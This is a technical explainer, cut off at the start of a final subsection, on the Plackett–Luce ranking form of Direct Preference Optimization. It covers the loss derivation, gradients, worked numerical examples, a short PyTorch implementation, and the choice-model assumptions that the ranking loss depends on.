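# The Plackett–Luce Form of Direct Preference Optimization

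## Background: preferences, implicit rewards and rankings

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains a language model on people's judgments about which responses are better. In its familiar form, a person compares two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. This form uses the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, a statistical model that gives the probability that one item beats another. Appendix A.3 of the paper extends the argument to rankings of $K$ responses by using the Plackett–Luce model instead, which gives the probability of a whole ordering. This yields a loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimize) for complete rankings, which later work, such as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*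 (2026), calls PL-DPO.

The appendix needs less than a page for this, because almost every step already appears in the argument for pairs.

### The usual route through a reward model

DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$, which is higher for responses that people would like better. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. RLHF suits goals that are hard to specify in advance, such as the right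 tone for a nervous user.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set up the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues start from. They showed labelers four continuations of a passage and asked for the best one, reasoning that a person who has already read the prompt can judge several options with little extra effort. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote descriptive passages that labelers preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

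Ranked preference data was already being collected, and split into pairs, before DPO. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They trained the reward model on all the pairs in each ranking, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine, rather than fitting a model of rankings. When they shuffled the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each of the $K$ responses to a prompt appeared in as many as $K-1$ updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this and saved computation, since the network had to process each response only once.

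The reinforcement learning step needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a language model that chases the score without limit drifts into text where the score means little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this step. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions; here it means the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses.) The objective is

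$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the difference. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some randomness in the output and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers' judgments of style did not cover.

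Most teams have maximised this objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues object that this approach is fragile and takes a lot of computation, because it involves training several models and sampling fresh text throughout.

### The optimal policy and the implicit reward

For any given reward function the penalised objective has an exact solution:

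$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divides by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ makes differences in reward matter more. If two responses' rewards differ by 0.5, then at $\beta=0.1$, the default setting in the DPO experiments, the odds of the better response over the worse one rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, relative to the reference policy. At $\beta=0.5$, the setting for summarisation, they rise by a factor of about 2.7.

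The proof is short. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]-r(x,y)/\beta$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. By the definition of $\pi^*$, the sum $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta$ equals $\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)$. The quantity to minimise is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x).$$

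Because $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL divergence affects which $\pi$ is optimal, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal.

Ziegler and colleagues had written down this solution before 2023 and used it to check how close their trained policies came to the optimum on a task with a known reward. They drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them, but this took too much computation once the optimal policy was far from the reference. The difficulty comes from the partition function, which sums over every possible response. With continuations of 24 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, each prompt had roughly $10^{113}$ possible responses.

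Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is easy to compute because it needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to one response. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, turns this term into the implicit reward, $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable. The second term is still intractable, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

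### Pairs: the Bradley–Terry model and the usual DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of preference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way; a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

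Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. When the expression for the reward in terms of the optimal policy goes into it, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference policy. Fitting $\pi_\theta$ by maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the parameters under which the recorded preferences are most probable, then means minimising

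$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)\big],$$

where $s_w$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response $y_w$, $s_l$ is that of the rejected response $y_l$, and the average runs over the recorded comparisons. This is the usual, pairwise form of DPO. It has the shape of an ordinary classification loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training.

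Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The update's weight is large when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and close to zero when the preferred response already has a much higher reward. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential. A baseline that raised one probability and lowered the other without the weight responded to Reddit posts by repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

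### Rankings as repeated choice

A person who ranks three responses gives more information than a person who compares two, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a third item. The Plackett–Luce model supplies one by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person first picks the best response from all of them, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. At every stage, each remaining response has a chance proportional to its exponentiated reward. For three responses, with $r_i$ short for $r(x,y_i)$,

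$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ y_3\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}\times\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

Suppose the exponentiated rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The order $y_1\succ y_2\succ y_3$ then has probability $\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the exact reverse has probability $\tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{5}=\tfrac{1}{15}$. In general, if $r_{(k)}$ is the reward of the response in position $k$ of a ranking $\tau$,

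$$P(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{e^{r_{(k)}}+e^{r_{(k+1)}}+\dots+e^{r_{(K)}}}.$$

The last factor is always 1 because only one option remains, so some later papers, including *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), stop the product at $K-1$. With $K=2$ the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Appendix A.3 loosely describes the probability of a choice as proportional to the reward itself, but the equation beneath uses the exponentiated reward. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026), which applies the same ranking form of DPO to video captions, describes this correctly.

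The Plackett–Luce model has two sources. The first is R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), which contains the rule for a single choice. Luce's axiom, as stated by Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) in *Modelling rankings in R*, is that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are on offer. This leads to choice probabilities proportional to a fixed positive "worth" for each item, a role that the exponentiated reward plays in DPO. Luce also proposed a Ranking Postulate, under which people build an ordering by successive choices from what remains. The axiom and the postulate together imply the Plackett–Luce family, as Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*. The second source is R. L. Plackett's *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), which defined a distribution over the $r!$ orderings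 of $r$ objects and applied it to voting data from elections. Plackett's general scheme allows up to $r!-1$ parameters, enough to give every ordering its own probability, whereas the model in use today has one parameter per object.

The same rankings can also be generated without stages. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, recount a result that Yellott published in 1977. If each item's score is its reward plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), sorting the items by score produces orderings that follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. Deleting an item leaves the scores of the others, and so their order, unchanged, a property Li and colleagues call context independence. Pairs taken from a Plackett–Luce ranking therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model that ordinary DPO assumes. In the example with worths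 3, 2 and 1, the three orderings that place $y_1$ somewhere above $y_2$ have a total probability of $\tfrac{3}{5}$, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for those two responses on their own. However, several pairs from one ranking are not independent of each other, and people may not actually rank responses this way.

The first factor in the product also has a precedent in language model training. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four continuations and fitted their reward model with the probability $e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$ for the chosen item $b$, which is the first stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking.

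### Where rankings appear in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues mention rankings only briefly before the appendix. They note in parentheses in Section 3 that Plackett–Luce models fit the framework when several ranked answers are available. In Section 4, after the derivation for pairs, they refer the reader to the appendix for the general case. They then substitute the implicit reward into the ranking probability in Appendix A.3 and write down the resulting loss.

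Section 5 groups reward functions into classes, where two functions belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. Under the Plackett–Luce model, all members of a class give the same probability to every ranking (Lemma 1), and they all lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty (Lemma 2). Theorem 1 shows that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ for some policy $\pi$. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such function. The implicit reward can therefore produce any ranking probabilities that an explicit Plackett–Luce reward can. However, the theorem allows any policy, and a particular network may be unable to represent the required one.

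The paper's theory extends to rankings, but all of its DPO results come from the pairwise loss. These include a 61% win rate against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO. The printed code also accepts only pairs, and its inputs include one list of indices for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. Pairs suited two of the three tasks because the data already consisted of comparisons between two texts. In the dialogue dataset, for example, each of the 170,000 conversations ends with two candidate replies and a label for the better one.

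In the third task, the policy had to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and the completions were scored by a sentiment classifier instead of a human judge. Rafailov and colleagues sampled 4 completions for each of 25,000 openings. Except for ties, the classifier's scores ranked all four completions in each set, so a ranking loss could have used every set whole. They instead split each set into its 6 possible pairs, 150,000 in all.

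## How the ranking loss is derived and what it does in training

Appendix A.3 derives the loss in three equations. Equation 18 gives the Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking in terms of the unknown reward behind people's judgments. Equation 19 rewrites this probability in terms of the optimal policy, and Equation 20 turns it into a loss for the policy being trained.

### From rewards to a loss

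Write $y_{(k)}$ for the response in position $k$ of a ranking $\tau$, and $r^*$ for the unknown reward. Equation 18 is the product formula for rankings given earlier, with $r^*$ as the reward. Rewriting $r^*$ in terms of the optimal policy splits its exponential into two factors:

$$\exp\big(r^*(x,y)\big)=\exp\big(\beta\log Z(x)\big)\,\exp\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

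The first factor is the same for every response to the prompt. At stage $k$ it multiplies the numerator and each of the $K-k+1$ terms in the denominator, so it comes outside the sum and cancels. The same thing happens at every stage, whatever the length of the ranking, so only the second factor remains. With $u^*(y)$ as shorthand for that factor, Equation 19 is

$$p^*(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{u^*(y_{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}u^*(y_{(j)})}.$$

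The partition function $Z(x)$ cancels because the model exponentiates the rewards. If people chose in proportion to the reward itself, as the appendix's prose describes, $\beta\log Z(x)$ would appear once in the numerator and $K-k+1$ times in the denominator, so it would not cancel.

As in the argument for pairs, the last step replaces $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ and takes the negative log-likelihood. With $s_{(k)}$ for the implicit reward, or score, of the response in position $k$, the loss for one ranking is

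$$\ell=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}},$$

and Equation 20 averages this over the dataset. The printed version runs to $K$, which adds only $\log 1=0$. With $K=2$ a single term remains, $-\log[e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})]=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$, which is pairwise DPO.

The quantity $e^{s}$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that training has made 100 times as probable has a weight of 1.58, compared with 1 for a response whose probability has not changed. Large changes in likelihood therefore produce modest changes in the ranking probabilities.

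### Why dropping the partition function loses nothing

The implicit reward leaves out the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, but Rafailov and colleagues prove in Section 5 of the DPO paper that it can still express any Plackett–Luce ranking probabilities.

For Lemma 1, let $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Each exponentiated reward gains the factor $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels at every stage just as the partition function did, so $r$ and $r'$ cannot be distinguished using any number of rankings. Statisticians call this an under-specification of the Plackett–Luce family and usually remove it with an extra constraint, such as fixing one item's reward at zero. DPO instead constrains the rewards to correspond to a policy whose probabilities sum to one.

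The proof of Theorem 1 subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from an arbitrary reward function $r$, which gives a reward that meets this constraint. The subtraction changes $r$ only by a function of the prompt. By the formula for the optimal policy, the result equals $\beta\log[\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=1$. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give $\log Z=1.309$, and subtracting it from each reward leaves 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. These are the log-ratios of a policy with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to the reference policy. Rewards of 7, 6 and 5 give $\log Z=6.309$, so the log-ratios are the same.

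Proposition 1, the uniqueness result, also follows from the constraint that each policy's probabilities sum to one. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ had implicit rewards that differed by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y\mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Summing over all responses gives $e^{f(x)/\beta}=1$, so $f(x)=0$.

### The gradient

The DPO paper gives the gradient only for pairs. Its Section 4 states the formula correctly, but the derivation in Appendix A.4 swaps the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient for rankings follows easily from an observation in *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) that the ranking loss is a sum of $K-1$ ordinary classification losses. The first is for picking the top response out of all $K$, the next is for picking the second out of the remaining $K-1$, and so on down to the last two.

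Let $p^{(k)}_{(j)}$ be the probability, under the current scores, of choosing $y_{(j)}$ at stage $k$. The loss at that stage is $-s_{(k)}+\log\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_{(j)}}$. Its derivative is $-(1-p^{(k)}_{(k)})$ with respect to the score of the response that the person chose, and $+p^{(k)}_{(j)}$ with respect to the score of each response still waiting. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so each stage raises the chosen response and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability. The reference policy is fixed, which means that a change in a score is $\beta$ times the change in $\log\pi_\theta$. Putting the stages together gives

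$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j>k}p^{(k)}_{(j)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{(k)}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{(j)}\mid x)\Big].$$

In this form, the update is a weighted sum of pairwise updates, one for each pair in the ranking. All-pairs DPO has the same bracketed terms but weights each pair by $e^{s_{(j)}}/(e^{s_{(k)}}+e^{s_{(j)}})$. The denominator in the ranking loss also includes every other response left at that stage, so each pair gets a smaller weight, except for the pair formed by the last two responses, which has the same weight in both losses.

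A single stage can be used alone as a training method. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024) uses it to train recommender systems on data with one preferred item and several rejected ones. The gradient has the same structure, and a rejected item gets a larger share of the downward push if its implicit reward is high relative to those of the other rejected items.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) derive the total coefficient for each response in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They differentiate the log-likelihood, so their signs are the opposite of those for the loss. An update raises any response ranked above last if its choice probabilities, summed over all the stages that include it, total less than 1, and lowers it if they total more. The top response therefore always goes up, the bottom one always goes down,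 and those between can go either way.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a person ranks three responses A, B, C, and $\beta=0.1$. Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so all scores are zero, each of the six possible orders has probability $\tfrac16$, and the loss is $\log 6=1.792$.

Some updates later, suppose the log-ratios $\log[\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ are 4, 1 and −2. A has become about 55 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, B about 2.7 times, and C has fallen to roughly a seventh. The scores are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and their exponentials are 1.492, 1.105 and 0.819. The two stages have the probabilities

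$$\frac{1.492}{1.492+1.105+0.819}=0.437,\qquad \frac{1.105}{1.105+0.819}=0.574.$$

The ranking has probability 0.251 and the loss is 1.383. These scores already put the responses in the right order, so no other ranking of the three would have a lower loss. The reverse ranking, C, B, A, has the highest loss, 2.283. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* proves that the least probable ranking always lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest.

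The table gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's score at the start of training, at the scores above, and for a policy that ranks the responses in reverse order. A negative derivative means the update raises that response's score.

| Scores of A, B, C | Ranking loss: A, B, C | All-pairs DPO: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.667, −0.167, +0.833 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 | −0.563, −0.102, +0.665 | −0.780, 0, +0.780 |
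| −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.760, −0.251, +1.011 | −1.220, 0, +1.220 |

In the first row, the ranking loss gives A the coefficient $-(1-\tfrac13)=-\tfrac23$. B loses the first stage, which contributes $+\tfrac13$, and wins the second, which contributes $-\tfrac12$, totaling $-\tfrac16$. C loses both stages and gets $\tfrac13+\tfrac12=\tfrac56$. In all-pairs DPO, B's win over C cancels its loss to A because the scores are evenly spaced.

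The ranking loss and all-pairs DPO distribute their coefficients differently over the ranking. The overall size of the coefficients matters little, since a different learning rate would rescale them. In the ranking loss, the top response takes part in only one stage, so its coefficient cannot exceed 1 in size. The bottom response takes part in every stage, and its coefficient can approach $K-1$ if the policy strongly favours it. With eight responses and equal scores, the ranking loss gives coefficients of −0.875 to the first response and +1.718 to the last, and it raises the top five while lowering the bottom three. All-pairs DPO gives −3.5 and +3.5, and it raises the top four while lowering the bottom four.

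### Relative and absolute likelihoods

The coefficients in each row of the table sum to zero because, at every stage, the upward push on the chosen response equals the combined downward push on the others. Adding the same amount to all $K$ scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If the log-ratios in the example were −1, −4 and −7 instead of 4, 1 and −2, the loss would still be 1.383, even though all three responses, including the one the person liked best, would be less probable than under the reference policy.

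This is consistent with Proposition 1, which rules out a shift in the implicit reward only when it applies to every possible response to the prompt. A dataset lists only $K$ of these responses, and the listed ones can all lose probability together as long as unlisted ones gain it.

Asadi and colleagues trace to the same gap a problem that several earlier papers had reported in pairwise DPO, where the preferred response becomes less probable during training, sometimes along with the rejected one. In their example, with $\beta=1$, the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the target is satisfied whenever the first is 20 times the second. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy it and make both responses more probable than before, but 0.004 and 0.0002 also satisfy it and make both less probable. (The paper misprints 0.004 as 0.001, which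 would give a ratio of 5.) A full ranking of $K$ responses constrains $K-1$ differences between scores instead of one, but all the scores can still rise or fall by the same amount.

Their remedy is to penalize the square of the summed implicit rewards, which grows when the rewards of both responses move far in the same direction. They tested this penalty on pairs but note that it can in principle be added to any loss in their classification framework, including the ranking loss. An ordinary next-token loss on preferred text also affects absolute probabilities. But a fall in the probability of the best listed response is not always harmful. Asadi and colleagues observed that the best final models usually came from raising the probability of some responses not in the data.

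The coefficients also describe only the direct push on each response. Yamashita and colleagues point out that even a response with a coefficient of zero can change in probability, because all responses share the network's parameters.

### Computing the loss, and its older name

An implementation first computes the log-probability of each of the $K$ responses under the policy, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and does the same under the reference policy. The difference between the two, times $\beta$, is the score. With the scores in order from best to worst, the loss needs the logarithm of $\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_{(j)}}$ for each position, that is, over the tail of the ranking. A running total from the bottom up supplies all of these in one pass. In the example the three values are −0.2, 0.654 and 1.228, and subtracting each response's own score gives $0+0.554+0.828=1.383$, up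 to rounding. In PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, this takes three lines:

```
scores = beta * (policy_logps - ref_logps)   # shape (batch, K), best first
tails = scores.flip(-1).logcumsumexp(-1).flip(-1)
loss = (tails - scores).sum(-1).mean()
```

Running the language models takes up nearly all of the training time. In the coding experiments of Yamashita and colleagues, with eight responses per prompt, a more complicated loss that sums over many Plackett–Luce rankings added less than 0.1% to training time compared with a standard reinforcement learning objective. All-pairs DPO needs the same $K$ log-probabilities per model as the Plackett–Luce loss if the code reuses them. Rafailov and colleagues' published function allows this reuse because the same response can appear in several of its index pairs.

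The formula is fifteen years older than DPO. To help search engines order documents by relevance to a query, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) proposed training the scoring function on whole lists in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. Their loss, ListMLE, is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of the observed order. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explicitly matched the prompt to the query, the responses to the documents, and the implicit rewards to the relevance scores. With these substitutions, ListMLE is the same loss as Equation 20, so Liu, Qin and colleagues could compute it with RAX, an existing open-source library of ranking losses.

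DPO changes where the scores come from. A search engine's scoring function can output any numbers, and only their order affects the user. DPO's scores are implicit rewards, which depend on the probability the language model assigns to each text, so fitting the ranking also changes what the model writes.

The usual DPO software offers little support for the Plackett–Luce loss. A third-party summary of the code that Rafailov and colleagues released lists three losses, all of which work on pairs: DPO; conservative DPO, which allows for mislabelled pairs; and IPO, which uses a squared loss. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, likewise takes one chosen and one rejected response per example. In August 2026 its *DPO Trainer* page listed more than a dozen loss types, but not the Plackett–Luce loss. According to that page, the full version of one listed method, EXO, uses more than two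 responses, but TRL offers the pairwise variant.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends that users add their own loss by subclassing the trainer and replacing its `compute_loss` method. The subclass inherits data preparation, logging and checkpointing. A ranking loss would also require replacing the data preparation, which builds batches of pairs.

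## What the derivation assumes about rankings

The ranking loss depends on every assumption behind pairwise DPO and adds four of its own: that a third option does not affect the odds between two others, that people rank from the top down, that they produce a complete order without ties, and that only the order matters. Some of these have no effect when there are only two options, so the success of pairwise DPO is not evidence for them.

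### Assumptions carried over from pairs

The derivation inherits three assumptions about the policies and $\beta$ from Rafailov and colleagues, who assume that the class of policies is unrestricted, that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and that $\beta$ is above zero. The last two are easy to meet, since a language model's output layer gives every token some probability and developers choose $\beta$.

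The fourth assumption, a single latent reward, is more doubtful. It treats disagreement between annotators as random noise around one shared scale of quality. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Plackett–Luce formula is the same as the partial likelihood of the Cox model, which medical statisticians use for survival times. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time. In Plackett–Luce, utility takes the place of time, and the corresponding assumption can fail when an answer divides opinion. Nagpal therefore expects Plackett–Luce to misestimate preferences on polarising subjects, but gives only a theoretical argument and no experiment.

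Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The annotators split evenly on every pair, so the all-pairs DPO loss is lowest when the three scores are equal. For the ranking loss, let the worths (exponentiated scores) of A and C be fixed at 1 and let B's be $b$. The average loss is $\log(2+b)+\log(1+b)-\log b$, which is lowest at $b=\sqrt2$. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that fits this worth exactly raises the odds of B over A by a factor of $(\sqrt2)^{10}=32$ relative to the reference policy. Only half the annotators prefer B to A, and only half prefer it to C, though B may still be a sensible compromise.

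### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

Luce's axiom is also called independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Its standard difficulty is with near-duplicates. If two answers are almost identical, a third is different, and all three have the same reward, the Plackett–Luce model gives each a 1/3 chance of first place. But people who treat the duplicates as one option would choose the different answer half the time and each duplicate a quarter of the time. Language model data may well contain such duplicates, because developers often sample all the responses to a prompt from one model.

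Rankings would reveal the problem, but comparisons of two answers at a time would not, since each pair would still split evenly. If these people also keep the duplicates next to each other, the different answer comes first half the time, last half the time, and never second. A loss that uses only the first choice then gives it twice the worth of a duplicate. The full ranking loss gives it 0.78 times the worth, because last place counts heavily against a response. Although all three answers are equally good, at $\beta=0.1$ the first-choice loss would multiply the policy's odds of the different answer over a duplicate by 1,024, and the full ranking loss would divide them by about 12.

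*RLHF and IIA* (2023) demonstrates a related failure in reward models. A standard learning method could give GPT-3.5's responses higher scores than GPT-4's even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. According to the paper, the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairwise data, but it hinders the use of new query formats.

One remedy is a different model of choice. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend DPO to a family of choice models and call the result Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). A model qualifies if its probabilities depend on the responses only through their rewards and if its likelihood is practical to optimize. They mention but do not test the probit and nested logit models, which allow the random parts of people's judgments to be correlated, as they would be for near-duplicates. Their first condition is also an obstacle if read strictly,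 because no formula can determine from three equal rewards alone which two answers are alike. A developer would have to supply that information or remove near-duplicates before the ranking.

### Choosing from the top down

People could rank responses from the bottom up instead of the top down, discarding the worst one first. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) builds a ranking model on this process, making the chance of removing an item inversely proportional to its worth.

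If three responses have worths 4, 3 and 1, the top-down process ranks them from best to worst with probability $\tfrac48\times\tfrac34=0.375$. Under elimination, the weights for removal are the reciprocals $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac13$ and 1. The third response is removed first with probability 0.632, and the second is removed next with probability 0.571, so the same ranking has probability 0.361. The weakest response ranks first 12.5% of the time under the top-down process and 8.2% under elimination.

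Both processes nevertheless give the same probability for every pair. Under either one, the response with worth 4 beats the one with worth 3 in $\tfrac47$ of cases, whether people see the two alone or rank them among others. Paired data therefore cannot distinguish the processes. Using all-pairs DPO doesn't require knowing which process people used, but using the ranking loss does. The table shows the worths that would minimize each loss with unlimited data in the three examples so far.

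| How people rank | All-pairs DPO | Full ranking loss | First choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half C, B, A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.41, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Two duplicates count as one option (different answer listed last) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.78 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Worst first, with true worths 4, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | 3.55, 2.67, 1 | 6.49, 4.77, 1 |

All-pairs DPO is less sensitive to whether people rank from the top down because it uses only the pairwise frequencies. The ranking loss makes fuller use of the data when people choose this way, but its reward estimates can be wrong when they do not.

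Building a ranking from best to worst is not equivalent to building it from worst to best with the signs of the rewards reversed. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that reversing the rankings in the Plackett–Luce family gives a different family of distributions, whereas the Mallows model, which bases a ranking's probability on its distance from a central ranking, is reversible.

The elimination model would also work with DPO, since the partition function cancels from its probabilities in the same way. The loss for one ranking would be

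$$\sum_{k=2}^{K}\Big(s_{(k)}+\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-s_{(j)}}\Big).$$

For three responses with equal scores, its derivatives are −0.833, +0.167 and +0.667, from the top response to the bottom. These are the derivatives of the usual ranking loss in reverse order with opposite signs, so the largest in magnitude is now on the top response instead of the bottom one.

### Ties and responses that cannot be compared

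Equation 20 needs a strict order of all $K$ responses, which many sources of feedback do not provide. A grader may give two responses the same mark, which is a tie, or each of two programs may pass a test that the other fails, which makes them incomparable. Li and colleagues point out that an assessor may see no order between two items without considering them equal. In their model, each item has several hidden weights and ranks above another only if all its weights are higher. With a single weight per item, this becomes the Plackett–Luce model.

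Putting tied responses in an arbitrary order can push one of them the wrong way. Suppose A beats B and C, which are tied, but the dataset lists them as A, B, C. At equal scores, the derivative of the ranking loss is −0.167 for B and +0.833 for C, so a gradient step raises B's score and lowers C's. If the loss left B and C unordered, both derivatives would be +0.333 and both scores would fall. All-pairs DPO avoids the problem by leaving out the tied pair.

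Turner and colleagues implement an extension of the Plackett–Luce model that allows ties. The methods proposed for DPO mostly leave the order of tied responses unspecified.

#### Using only the first choice

When one response beats all the others, the simplest method is the single-stage S-DPO from *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Its Plackett–Luce likelihood is still exact because, once the winner is in first place, the probabilities of all possible orders of the losers add up to one. For the same reason, a loss for the top $k$ responses can stop after $k$ stages.

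*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss to teach models to follow subjective instructions, such as a request for an encouraging tone. The losing responses are made by removing some of these requirements from the prompt or reversing them, and the resulting failures have no natural order. The paper also shows that the loss is equivalent to InfoNCE, a standard loss for learning to tell a correct example from several wrong ones. The finished models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so the overall benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of this loss.

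#### Adding up all consistent rankings

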